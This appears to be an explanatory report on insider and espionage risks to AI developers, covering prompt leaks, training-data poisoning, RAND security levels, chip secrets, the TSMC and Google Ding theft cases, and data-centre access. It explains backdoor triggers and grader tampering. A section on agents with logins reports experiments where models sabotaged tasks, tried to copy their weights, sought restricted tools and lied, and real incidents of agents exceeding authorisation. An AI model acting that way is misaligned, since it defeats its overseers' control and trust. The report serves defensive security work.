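Other people read users' prompts without having to break in. On a marketplace for cheap access to models, some sellers switched on logging and kept what customers sent. One seller took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. An intelligence service could presumably set up as a seller too, which would be much easier than recruiting an insider. But it would collect only what its own customers happened to send. To read the conversations of a particular person who deals directly with a large developer, it would still need a way into that developer.

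Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese lab had opened the secret links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. One of these links appeared 24 days later in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the prompt, even if the people in the chat were investigating Dragos's complaint. The Chinese company MiniMax later said that its security system had extracted links from some forwarded requests and visited some of them. It said it had switched this off for the affected routes and had found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026).

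Ordinary engineering work can also leave copies in unexpected places. Together AI, which runs models for other companies, had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing. Faisal (2026) reported in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that one of the company's AI coding agents published a credential that unlocked the store, and an intruder then downloaded the samples. Another provider, NEAR AI, acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder who got onto a server could have watched users' requests as the machine processed them, including those made in confidential mode.

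Contractors sometimes read users' conversations as part of the job. The copywriter at Mercor was later offered work that apparently involved rating real users' chats, many from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. The training session was due to start 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

### Where altered data would do damage

Data poisoning means altering training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. A saboteur could make a model worse at mathematics by corrupting the answers to practice problems. A saboteur could also create a backdoor by adding examples that pair a rare phrase with some behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A backdoor is harder to notice because the trained model behaves normally until the phrase appears.

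Graders are an especially good place to tamper because training uses the same grader repeatedly. A grader that gives credit for skipping a security check rewards the habit on every task it scores, while a corrupted example teaches one wrong answer.

Stolen filtering rules and source lists can help a rival sabotage a model. A rival who has both knows which public sites the developer copies and what kind of text will get through the filters, and could then plant text on one of those sites without touching the developer's network. Partly for this reason, Thiergart and colleagues list the inputs to a model among the assets a lab must protect. They also warn that an attacker might tamper with software and data together. Their draft standard requires labs to screen incoming data, but they acknowledge that no existing method reliably catches malicious content from a sophisticated attacker.

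Ordinary quality checks catch some bad data. Developers train a model with and without a new batch to see whether the batch helps, and 虎嗅网 reports that they have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. This test should expose data that lowers a model's scores, but it would probably miss a backdoor, which need not affect scores. Even accidental faults can go unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, and a check of 138 of the tasks found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Those faults survived in a public test although nobody was hiding them, so deliberate faults could also survive in a private dataset that few people read.

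Many people could introduce such faults. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. Managers don't always tell them which developer a project is for, which makes it harder to target one company, and other workers review what they write. Reports on the Mercor breach describe copied files and give no sign that anyone altered customers' data.

### Data compared with weights

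Training data and model weights need different protection because they differ in size, how long they stay valuable, what a thief needs to use them, and how many outsiders hold copies.

| Asset | Size | How long the value lasts | What a thief needs to use it | Who else holds copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Terabytes | Often months once the model is on sale | Chips to run the model | Cloud provider, some customers |
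| Filtered web text | Terabytes | Probably years | A full training run | Usually few |
| Expert tasks and graders | Often gigabytes | Until models solve the tasks reliably | Chips and a training team | Data suppliers and their contractors |
| User logs | Kilobytes per conversation | Hours for a password, decades for a medical secret | Someone to read them | Resellers, hosting companies, raters |

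Stolen weights are easier for a rival developer to use than stolen training data, because the model is already trained. A thief who takes a training corpus still has to pay for a training run, and may not know in what order or proportions the original team used the material. Reinforcement learning tasks can be useless without the simulated software they run in. An intelligence service can exploit user logs without a training run or simulated software, and can use a language model to read them.

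The size of model weights makes them harder to steal, and smaller datasets lack much of that protection. If each record takes up 50 kilobytes, a set of 10,000 user records that cost $4 million fits into half a gigabyte, and a minister's conversation with a chatbot would fit in an email. Copies are also spread across suppliers, and the developer's insider threat programme will not reach their employees unless the developer's contracts require suppliers to run programmes of their own.

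## Research methods and chip designs as espionage targets

Some of an AI developer's best research can be stated in a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide algorithmic insights into three kinds. The first kind, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data, improves training itself. The second improves a model after its main training, often at little cost. The third makes a finished model cheaper to run or gets better answers from it. An insight of any kind can be either an idea or the code that implements it.

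### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which a thief would have to copy much as they would any other large file. Other valuable methods are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that something like the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Limits on how much data a person can copy work well for weights but do not prevent leaks of this kind.

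A company can keep model weights on servers that few people need to access directly, but a research method is useful only if the people who build the models know it. Those people may include engineers, the staff who run the computers and the executives who approve the budget. Restricting access to the code is not enough to protect a method, because the method also exists in documents and in people's memories.

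Researchers also know which experiments failed, which stolen weights would not show, and could describe the main ones in half an hour.

Outsiders can work out some methods without a spy, as rival labs did after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. But a small change to the training procedure may leave no visible sign in the product, so a rival would have to discover it independently or steal it.

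A stolen method is slower to use than stolen weights, since the thief still needs computing power, data and good engineers to train a model with it. But it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods cut the computing needed for a given performance by about two thirds a year. At that rate, a lab with a third of the leader's computing power could make up the difference with methods a year more advanced.

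DeepSeek showed how far methods can substitute for hardware. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which competed with leading American models on several benchmarks. That figure excludes earlier experiments, and analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The run was still cheap by the standards of its American competitors, which shows why a state short of chips would want good methods, whether or not DeepSeek stole any.

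### Forty-four ways to lose a method

RAND published the report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in July 2026. It is based on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, which ten experts attended in person and ten contributed to remotely, and on eight follow-up interviews. The experts rated the feasibility of each attack, as in RAND's study of model weights. Three specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research, so the ratings are better evidence of how spies work than of how security rules would affect a laboratory.

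The 44 attack vectors fall into the same nine categories that RAND used for weights.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 2 | A flaw in the login system itself |
| Bypassing access control | 2 | A less secure copy of sensitive data |
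| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | A coding assistant that reveals restricted code |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribery, or drawing out secrets in conversation |
| Indirect access to data or networks | 9 | Watching a screen through a window |
| Physical access to systems | 9 | Reading over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Compromised third-party software |

The six additions to RAND's list for weights are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, shoulder surfing, former employees, drawing out secrets in conversation, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals secrets. Most involve people seeing, hearing or remembering something, which would rarely be enough to steal a terabyte of weights.

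The experts considered human intelligence the most serious threat. They also judged several attacks feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, including using exposed passwords and exploiting former employees. These attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes. Even without an attack, an employee who says too much in a conference talk may reveal a research method to a rival.

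### What the five levels add

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, which work like RAND's levels for model weights. Each level also includes the measures RAND proposed for weights at the same level.

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Software that detects intrusions on laptops, servers and networks; private copies of AI models for internal tests |
| 2 | Sharing of sensitive research only with teams that need it; encrypted disks; managed phones; exit procedures for people who leave |
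| 3 | Formal compartments and sensitivity labels; background screening; monitoring for unusual behaviour; a ban on personal devices for research and on USB drives |
| 4 | Two people to open the most sensitive material; networks cut off from the internet; shielded rooms; controls on travel, publication and remote work |
| 5 | Security-cleared staff; isolated facilities; one compartment per person; separate suppliers for different compartments |

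An insider threat programme becomes essential at level 3, because theft can happen entirely through one knowledgeable employee. Many companies probably already do most of what levels 1 and 2 require. Level 3 is noticeably inconvenient, but defence contractors work under similar measures.

Compartmentalisation, which divides information so that each person sees only the part the job requires, provides much of the protection from level 2 upwards, but it makes it harder for colleagues to share information. In an example from the report, a researcher who chooses training data wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. In a company with no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel. At level 2, her manager asks the other team for a summary. At level 4, two authorised people must approve her request, and the summary she gets carries a hidden marker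 that would identify her copy if it leaked.

At level 5, an employee with a question about the recipe does not know who works on it. She sends the question to administrators who are not cleared to read technical material. Two researchers in another building write an answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it on a removable drive to a handover point, where a rule requires two people to be present. An answer that once took a minute could easily take days. Such questions are common in research, and people will stop asking many of them.

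The upper levels also affect employees' private lives. At level 4, staff with access to the most sensitive methods must report relationships that might expose them to pressure, and anyone with any access needs approval to travel abroad. Staff can work remotely only from approved fixed locations, guards may search people as they leave, and the company reviews papers and social media profiles that might touch on secret work. Developers cannot use outside AI coding assistants, though a company that builds such models can presumably run one on its own isolated network.

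Level 5 bans remote work on protected methods and may require staff to live on or beside the site. It limits access to people cleared by a single country and rules out routine sharing with foreign colleagues. These limits would be especially disruptive for American AI companies, which recruit researchers worldwide. The rules allow no exceptions, even when systems are down.

Workshop participants with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for measures such as soundproof rooms, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential for defending against a state. Neither side disputed that the strictest measures cost a great deal.

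The choice is harder because secure buildings and clearance procedures can take years to set up, and a company has to start before it knows which of its future discoveries will need them. Some methods stay valuable for years, but others give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks and are not worth moving a research team into a shielded building. Preparing one small site for a few projects would keep the option open without imposing level 5 on everybody.

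### What a data centre reveals about chips

The AI industry also keeps chip designs secret, but AI data centres hold few of them. A designer such as Nvidia describes a chip's circuits in code and turns that code into a detailed layout. A manufacturer then makes masks, the plates used to print each layer's pattern onto silicon. It also needs process recipes, which specify the gases, temperatures, timings and machine settings for a long series of steps. The design files stay with the designer, and the masks and recipes stay with the manufacturer. Nobody needs them to run a data centre, so even an administrator with access to every machine there could not copy them.

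An AI data centre holds finished chips. A laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph each layer under an electron microscope. The photographs show how the designer arranged the main blocks, how much memory the chip has, and what the transistors look like. Reconstructing the full circuit is a huge job when a chip has tens of billions of transistors. The photographs also show the result of each manufacturing step, but not how to repeat it.

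A state does not need an insider to get a chip that is on general sale, because it can buy or smuggle one. A missing chip matters more if the company designed it for its own use or received it early for testing. Data centre operators also get confidential specifications for future hardware, since they have to plan power and cooling long before the machines arrive. A rival could learn from those documents what hardware is coming and roughly when.

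Firmware reveals how a chip starts up, manages its power and checks that its software is genuine. A copy would help an attacker look for flaws in those checks, which is serious if the chip is meant to keep model weights encrypted. It would help a rival designer much less, because firmware controls the circuits without describing them. Manufacturers also often encrypt firmware.

The most useful chip-related secrets in a data centre concern how thousands of chips work together. They include the network layout, the software that divides a training run among the machines, and the records of what runs slowly or breaks. If each chip fails once in five years on average, about 27 chips in a cluster of 50,000 will fail every day, and a badly designed system might halt the whole run each time. A company wastes computing time while learning to keep such a cluster busy, and a rival with its records could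 avoid some of that waste. The Google engineer Linwei Ding took files of roughly this sort, on Google's AI chips and the clusters built from them.

### Whether stolen code is quicker to use than a stolen chip design

A thief can run stolen AI code as soon as they have suitable computers, but must get a chip manufactured to use a stolen chip design. By this argument, AI code deserves more protection than chip designs because the victim has less time to react to its theft.

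A complete chip design is hard to exploit after it is stolen. A layout follows the rules of one manufacturer's process, so a thief who uses another factory must redo much of it and test it again. Masks for an advanced chip are expensive, production takes months, and the first version may not work. By the time a copy works, the original designer may be selling a newer chip.

American export controls make stolen chip designs more valuable to China. A company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to copy them, but a state that cannot buy enough has to make its own, and any knowledge that improves those chips is worth having. The controls also make a stolen design harder for China to manufacture, because they cover the machines that make advanced chips and restrict foreign factories from producing such chips for Chinese customers.

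This makes spies more interested in knowledge that their state can use with its existing factories. Process recipes could help those factories improve. Ideas about memory, or about how chips exchange data, can still work with an older manufacturing process. A country with weaker chips can also compensate by connecting more of them, which makes cluster software more valuable, and by using better training methods.

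The difference in how quickly a thief can use stolen code and stolen chip secrets is also smaller than it looks. Engineers write the fastest AI code for a particular chip, so a thief with different chips has to rewrite parts of it, although the underlying idea transfers more easily. Some chip secrets are immediately useful to people who don't plan to make chips, as a case in Taiwan showed.

### The theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets

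TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, calls one of its newest manufacturing generations 2-nanometre. Chen Li-ming was a yield engineer at TSMC, working to raise the share of chips that come out usable. He left for the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, the local subsidiary of a Japanese company that sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. In his new job, he wanted to win orders for TSMC's most advanced production lines.

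From August 2023, Chen Li-ming asked former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops and photographed the screens with his phone, according to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. Two of them, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, still worked at TSMC. A third engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database he wanted, so he logged in with an unwitting colleague's account. He sent Chen Li-ming photographs between May 2024 and June 2025.

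The files covered how etching machines, which cut circuit patterns into silicon, performed in 2-nanometre production. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, the photographs let Tokyo Electron evaluate and improve its own machines. An equipment maker could use such data immediately, without a chip design or a factory.

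The court also found that Chen Wei-chieh had accessed secrets of a later process. Bruyas (2026), in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*, describes it as a 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process, while Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* gives 14 nanometres. Bruyas is probably right, because the court called the technology critical to keeping TSMC's lead, and 14-nanometre chips are more than a decade old.

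TSMC's internal monitoring eventually detected abnormal access to confidential files. The company filed a complaint on 8 July 2025, nearly two years after the first photographs, and investigators carried out searches later that month. Fortune (2025) reported that prosecutors arrested six people and that Tokyo Electron dismissed an employee of its Taipei unit. In August prosecutors charged Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko. They later charged Tokyo Electron Taiwan with failing to supervise Chen Li-ming. In January 2026 they brought further charges, adding as defendants Chen Wei-chieh and Lu Yi-yin, a Tokyo Electron Taiwan executive who had deleted some of the photographs.

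The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court gave its verdict on 27 April 2026.

| Defendant | Sentence | Position at the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | 10 years | Final, after the Supreme Court rejected the appeal |
| Chen Wei-chieh | 6 years | Final, after the Supreme Court rejected the appeal |
| Wu Ping-chun | 3 years | Final, no appeal |
| Ko Yi-ping | 2 years | Final, no appeal |
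| Lu Yi-yin | 10 months, suspended | Appeal pending |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), suspended | Must pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury |

Bruyas explains that Wu and Ko got shorter terms because they confessed and TSMC forgave them in writing. Theirs were the first convictions under the part of Taiwan's National Security Act that protects "national core key technologies", a category that includes manufacturing techniques for chips below 14 nanometres.

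No foreign government appears in the case. TSMC told the court that the secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron and its Taiwanese subsidiary, and Tokyo Electron denied any organisational involvement. But investigators found TSMC material still in the subsidiary's cloud storage, where an intruder might have reached it. In June 2026 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that TSMC and Tokyo Electron still had a good supply relationship, according to DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026).

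The thefts required very little skill; a marketing employee with a phone and some old friends was enough. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, a basic measure at RAND's level 1, might have stopped Chen Wei-chieh from using a colleague's account. Wu and Ko would have been harder to stop, because their laptops could open the files and photographing a screen leaves no record of a copied file. Chen Li-ming no longer worked at TSMC, so he probably took his pictures outside its buildings, where a ban on phones at work would have made no difference. Confining sensitive files to approved places might have helped, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce that rule only at level 4, among the defences against leading intelligence agencies.

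In a later case that does involve China, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager on 20 July 2026 for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents to pass on chip secrets (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). Prosecutors said the case grew out of an investigation into a suspected spy network linked to the Chinese military.

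## Who can reach these assets at a data centre

People can reach the assets in a data centre by touching the machines, logging in to them, using the keys that decrypt what they store, or knowing how the systems work. Few jobs involve all four. A technician who opens dozens of machines a week may be unable to log in to any of them, and a researcher may use a model every day without seeing the building it runs in. Only one per cent of Google's staff get to visit a data centre, according to Wong's *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (2020).

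### An encrypted drive and an administrator's login

A technician who replaces a failed drive holding part of a frontier model could take the old drive home. If the company encrypted the drive, its contents would be unreadable without the key, and a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many to guess. Even with the key, the technician would probably have only a fragment of the model, because large storage systems spread each file over many drives.

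An administrator who can give their own account permission to read the weights can do so without physical access to a drive, because the storage system decrypts them automatically for any program with that permission. Getting terabytes out of the building unnoticed is still hard. An administrator who also controls the key service, which stores the encryption keys and restricts who can use them, can decrypt stolen drives and backup copies too.

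Keys are of little use to someone who can't reach the encrypted data. A company can therefore give different people control of keys and storage, so that a spy has to recruit both. The draft SL5 standard also calls for two people to approve sensitive operations on weights or keys.

Drive encryption does not protect data in use. Chips calculate with decrypted numbers, so the weights are readable inside a running machine unless it has confidential computing, hardware protection that shields data from the machine's own administrators. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial versions do not cover physical attacks on the chip. A skilled technician alone with a running machine is therefore a bigger worry than one who steals an encrypted drive.

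Google plans for an attacker who already has legitimate access to the data centre floor. Google Cloud's *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center* (2024) describes machines with their spare ports removed or disabled, and locked racks in some places. Staff can open these racks only with a valid, time-limited reason. If a rack door alarm goes off and someone opens a machine inside, the system can stop the work running there, wipe sensitive data and cut the rack off from the network. These controls don't prevent someone from damaging the hardware, but Google concludes that an intruder who got to a machine could not extract any data. That is the company's own judgement of its design.

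### What each job can reach

The limits depend on the site. If a company encrypts its drives but lets administrators work freely on running machines, the limits would be roughly as follows.

| Role | Weights | Training data and user logs | Research methods | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction crews | None | None | None | Walls, power lines and cable routes |
| Guards and cleaners | None | None, apart from papers and screens | Papers and screens in offices | Any room they patrol or clean |
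| Facilities engineers | None | None | Hints from power and cooling records | Power and cooling, often close to the machines |
| Hardware technicians | Encrypted drives | Encrypted drives | Cluster layout and fault records | Almost everything |
| Chip vendors' field staff | Fragments in diagnostic files | Fragments in diagnostic files | How the developer uses the chips | Chips and firmware |
| Cloud administrators | Often all, on running machines | Often all, on running machines | Code on the machines | Remote control |
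| Developer's infrastructure engineers | Usually all | Most | Training code and cluster software | Remote control |
| Developer's researchers | Models they work on | Datasets they work on | The most, much of it in memory | Seldom any |
| Security team | Whatever its tools can open | Whatever its tools can open | Whatever its monitoring records | Doors, cameras and alarms |

Operators open large sites in stages, so construction crews can still be there after the machines arrive. At Abilene in Texas, the developer Crusoe is building a campus for OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle. The project would employ nearly 5,000 workers at its peak, according to Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two*. By March 2026 Crusoe had finished two of the eight buildings and was still working on the other six, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center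 project OpenAI didn't want*. Builders were therefore working next to chips already in use. They could also hide something in a wall or cable duct that nobody would look at again for years.

Facilities engineers rarely need to log in to the computers, but they use the kind of management software Lee describes, which tracks power and spare capacity across the racks. Someone reading its records could probably tell when a large training run started, roughly how many chips it used and how often it broke down.

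A chip vendor's field engineer may ask for a diagnostic file from a crashed machine. The file can contain whatever was in the machine's memory at the time, including parts of the model weights, and it leaves the site with the operator's approval.

The developer's infrastructure engineers, who keep the training systems running, probably have the most kinds of access. They can log in to the machines, often handle the keys, and know how the cluster works. A researcher may know more about the model but needs less of this other access. A spy is therefore likely to do better recruiting an infrastructure engineer to get the weights and a researcher to learn the methods.

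The security team is easy to forget because it runs the controls on everyone else. Its members can often read other people's files during an investigation, and they know which actions set off an alarm. Someone outside the team, such as an internal auditor, needs to check how its members use their access.

Buyers and security specialists disagree about how far to trust people who have only physical access to the machines. When Canada's government buys commercial cloud services, contractors with physical access to the data centres need only reliability screening, the country's basic check, according to the Government of Canada's *Annex C* (2019). For a separate system, contractors need a Secret clearance if they can see detailed designs or source code, or if they staff the operations centre, under the Government of Canada's *ITSM Security Classification Guide* (2019). On this view, knowledge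 of a system and logins to it are more dangerous than physical access.

The draft SL5 standard is far stricter than Canada's rule about physical access. Only people in its most closely vetted job grade may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a vendor's engineer, needs an escort throughout. Canada's rule is reasonable if encryption will stop anyone on site from getting the data, but Thiergart and colleagues are planning for states that might train and equip a technician to get round the encryption.

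### Who employs the people at Abilene

An AI developer may employ hardly anyone in the building that holds its model. A joint venture of Crusoe, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the data centre firm Primary Digital Infrastructure is building the Abilene campus, according to the property news outlet Bisnow. Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years. It also planned to buy about 400,000 Nvidia chips and lease the computing power to OpenAI, according to press reports quoted by the technology writer Siegler. Each of these companies can hire contractors, who can hire subcontractors. Crusoe is also building two data centres next door for Microsoft, which also develops AI, so some of the same people could work for both developers.

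Suppose a technician at such a site starts opening racks at three in the morning. The guards' employer has the door records and video, and the cloud company has the machine logs. A subcontractor may know that the technician has money troubles, and only the developer knows that an unreleased model was running in that row. A government agency's insider threat team could combine these facts, but here they are split among four companies, none of which can normally see another's personnel files.

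Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) contains its lease of a building with six data halls to CoreWeave, a cloud company. The lease gives an idea of how landlord and tenant divide the work. The landlord provides round-the-clock guards, keycards and cameras. It also cleans the offices and shared areas and maintains the liquid cooling and power units that serve the halls. CoreWeave looks after the inside of the halls and its own equipment, and can let its customers install machines there without asking the landlord.

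The landlord owes these duties only to CoreWeave, so an AI developer that rented computing from CoreWeave could not use the lease to demand better guards and would have to complain to CoreWeave instead. The landlord has six months after the first hall opens to obtain its security certificates, so a tenant could be running models there before an auditor has finished checking the building. Applied Digital's public filing omits the detailed security schedules, which would probably contain any rules on vetting guards and engineers.

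Morgan Lewis' *Data Center Lease Considerations*, guidance from an American law firm, also treats the landlord as a risk. It advises tenants to restrict access by landlords and their agents, and to address this in the maintenance and construction clauses as well. It adds that tenants often want to keep their identity secret. A subcontractor's cleaner may therefore not know whose machines are in the building. This secrecy helps against a spy looking for a way in, but makes it harder to explain to the cleaner why anyone would try to bribe them.

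A company in this chain can also be replaced. At a site in Somerset, New York, the landowner leases land to a company that sublets it to Akela, which leases data centre space to the cloud company Fluidstack. Google backs the deal with a $3.2 billion guarantee, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). Under TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025), Google can take over Fluidstack's lease if Fluidstack becomes insolvent or stops paying rent, and in some circumstances it must do so.

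Fluidstack's largest customers could then negotiate to stay for up to a year, but they would have to follow Google's reasonable security policies and let Google's representatives be present. If one of those customers were a rival AI developer, Google's representatives could be standing beside its machines. Under the same agreement, Fluidstack must pay the replacement cost of any Google equipment that its staff or subcontractors lose. For a lost drive, it would owe the price of a new one regardless of what was stored on it, although other contracts may cover the data.

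Cleared defence contractors must run an insider threat programme, but in a commercial supply chain the developer has to require this by contract. The draft SL5 standard calls for developers to pass security requirements down to subcontractors and to look into suppliers several steps removed.

The cloud company is probably best placed to run a joint programme day to day, since it operates the machines and deals with both the landlord and the developer. But its administrators are also the outsiders who can do the developer the most harm, so the developer needs its own record of who used the keys and who read the weights, kept where those administrators cannot edit it.

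### Sites abroad

If a data centre is abroad, the host government can also reach the machines. It can inspect the building, license the guards or order a local company to cooperate, and the company may not be allowed to tell its foreign customer. A local employee with family nearby may be unable to refuse a request from the security services. A good insider threat programme could identify that employee as vulnerable but could do little to protect them.

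Local law also determines which records a private employer can check, and it may limit how closely the employer monitors staff. A company could send its own people instead of hiring locally, but a large site needs many guards, electricians and technicians, and most of them will be local.

Lee's main examples are a planned American-Emirati data centre in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest AI data centre outside the United States, and sites in Malaysia, where land and energy are cheap. The United Arab Emirates has adopted Chinese 5G equipment and city-wide surveillance systems, and Lee warns that these could give the Chinese Communist Party access to the data centre. That is a large inference, because access to a phone network outside the building does not decrypt the drives inside it. However, cameras and phone records could reveal the first things a recruiter wants to know: who works at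 the site, where they live and whom they meet.

A developer can limit the damage by choosing what to send to each site. A site that only runs finished models for customers needs the weights and handles users' prompts, but it does not need the training data, the training code or early versions of the next model. Keeping the encryption keys at home gives only limited protection, because the machines abroad must be able to decrypt the weights to run the model. The home office can cut off a site it no longer trusts, but it cannot take back what someone there has already copied.

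### AI agents with logins

Some accounts at AI companies now belong to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. These agents write code, launch training runs and repair faults, and they need credentials to do it. An agent with an infrastructure engineer's permissions can reach nearly everything the engineer can reach remotely.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that such agents already meet the usual test for an insider risk. They reduce the official American definitions to two conditions, that insiders have authorised access to something valuable and that their use of it causes harm. An agent with a login meets the first condition, and a careless mistake is enough for the second because the definitions include unwitting harm. They write about government agencies and their contractors, where models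 now run on classified networks, but the reasoning applies equally to an agent that manages a training cluster.

But most of the definitions refer to "a person" or "personnel", as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, so a programme that follows them literally may leave out agents. They call this a coverage gap and want governments to close it by testing agents in realistic conditions, monitoring them continuously and restricting what they can do if both testing and monitoring fail.

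Much of the evidence that AI agents could act as insider threats comes from experiments, in which models have sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, sought access to restricted tools and lied about what they had done. Terry Childs, a network engineer, used his legitimate access to deny San Francisco control of parts of its own network, and an AI agent with similar permissions could do the same.

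A sceptic can reply that researchers designed many of these experiments to provoke bad behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues concede that a model which misbehaves in such a test may not do so at work. The sceptic might add that an agent is software, which companies already control with permissions and logs, and that much of an insider threat programme, such as checking people's debts or offering confidential talks about grievances, makes no sense for it.

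The first point is much weaker now, because in 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of real incidents in which its agents exceeded their authorisation, some involving other organisations' computers. Ordinary carelessness can also cause a leak, as it did with Together AI's coding agent. The second point is a good reason to choose different controls for agents, but not to leave them out of the programme.

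The draft SL5 standard does not yet contain measures specific to misaligned models, though Thiergart and colleagues expect its defences against states to provide much of the same protection. Operators can already give every agent its own account and make a named employee responsible for it. If an agent uses an engineer's login, investigators may be unable to tell whether the agent or the engineer copied a file.

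## What the known insider cases show

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company happened at Google. Linwei Ding joined as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software platform that runs Google's AI data centres, on a part that helped GPUs work efficiently for Google and the companies that rent its machines. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that manages it and the AI models that run on it.

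### What Ding copied

Ding uploaded Google's files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000. By the trial, the count was 1,255 documents, totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors built their case on 105 of these documents, which they sorted into seven categories of trade secret.

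The seven categories covered the machines that train and run models, but not model weights or training data. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), the first version of the charges, listed specifications for versions 4 and 6 of the TPU, Google's own AI chip. It also listed specifications for Google's GPU systems and for the program that distributes work among thousands of chips. Google did not announce its sixth-generation TPU until May 2024, so Ding had details of it more than a year before the public did. The later charges added a network card that Google designed to move data quickly between machines.

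The two sides disagreed about what the documents were worth. Prosecution experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer that had taken Google over ten years to develop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). His lawyers replied that Google had already published some of the information in patents. One of them compared each document to a single piece of a complex puzzle and argued that the real value lay in the billions Google had spent on its data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The documents would have saved a well-funded rival a lot of trial and error, but Ding had no data centre to use them in.

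In June 2022, less than a month after Ding first uploaded Google documents, the head of a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800). Ding spent nearly five months in China from late October 2022, and met investors on Rongshu's behalf while Google still employed him. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for managing AI clusters. That November he circulated a company document that described Google's platform of ten thousand chips and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors told the jury that Ding copied more as the business developed, and that he uploaded more documents when investors asked for more technical detail.

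### The controls that missed him

Google already had many of the controls that security guides recommend. The indictment describes them in some detail, partly because prosecutors had to show that Google took reasonable steps to keep its secrets.

| Google's control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Access to sensitive files only for staff whose work involved them | Ding's work involved them |
| Software that watches for company data leaving the network | Ding first copied the contents into a notes application on his work laptop, and the software missed the uploads |
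| Logs of network activity | The logs recorded the uploads, but Google did not find them there until December 2023 |
| Badge readers at office entrances | A former intern scanned Ding's badge while he was in China |
| An alarm if someone's badge and login appear in different places | The indictment does not say whether it went off |
| Reduced network access from China | Ding still managed to upload files from there in December 2023, though Google noticed |
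| A contract that forbids conflicting outside work | Ding told Google about neither of his Chinese companies |

The first of these controls may have been looser than the indictment suggests. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They also said that nobody seemed to understand the company's confidentiality labels, and that one item marked "Confidential" was a cartoon. The jury still found that the documents were trade secrets, so it accepted that Google's precautions were reasonable, but a company can meet that legal test and still give far too many people access to a chip specification.

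A limit on the amount of copying would probably not have caught Ding either. He copied 1,255 documents over the year, or about 25 a week, which is an unremarkable amount of reading for an engineer. The destination was suspicious, because an engineer has little reason to keep sending work documents to a personal account.

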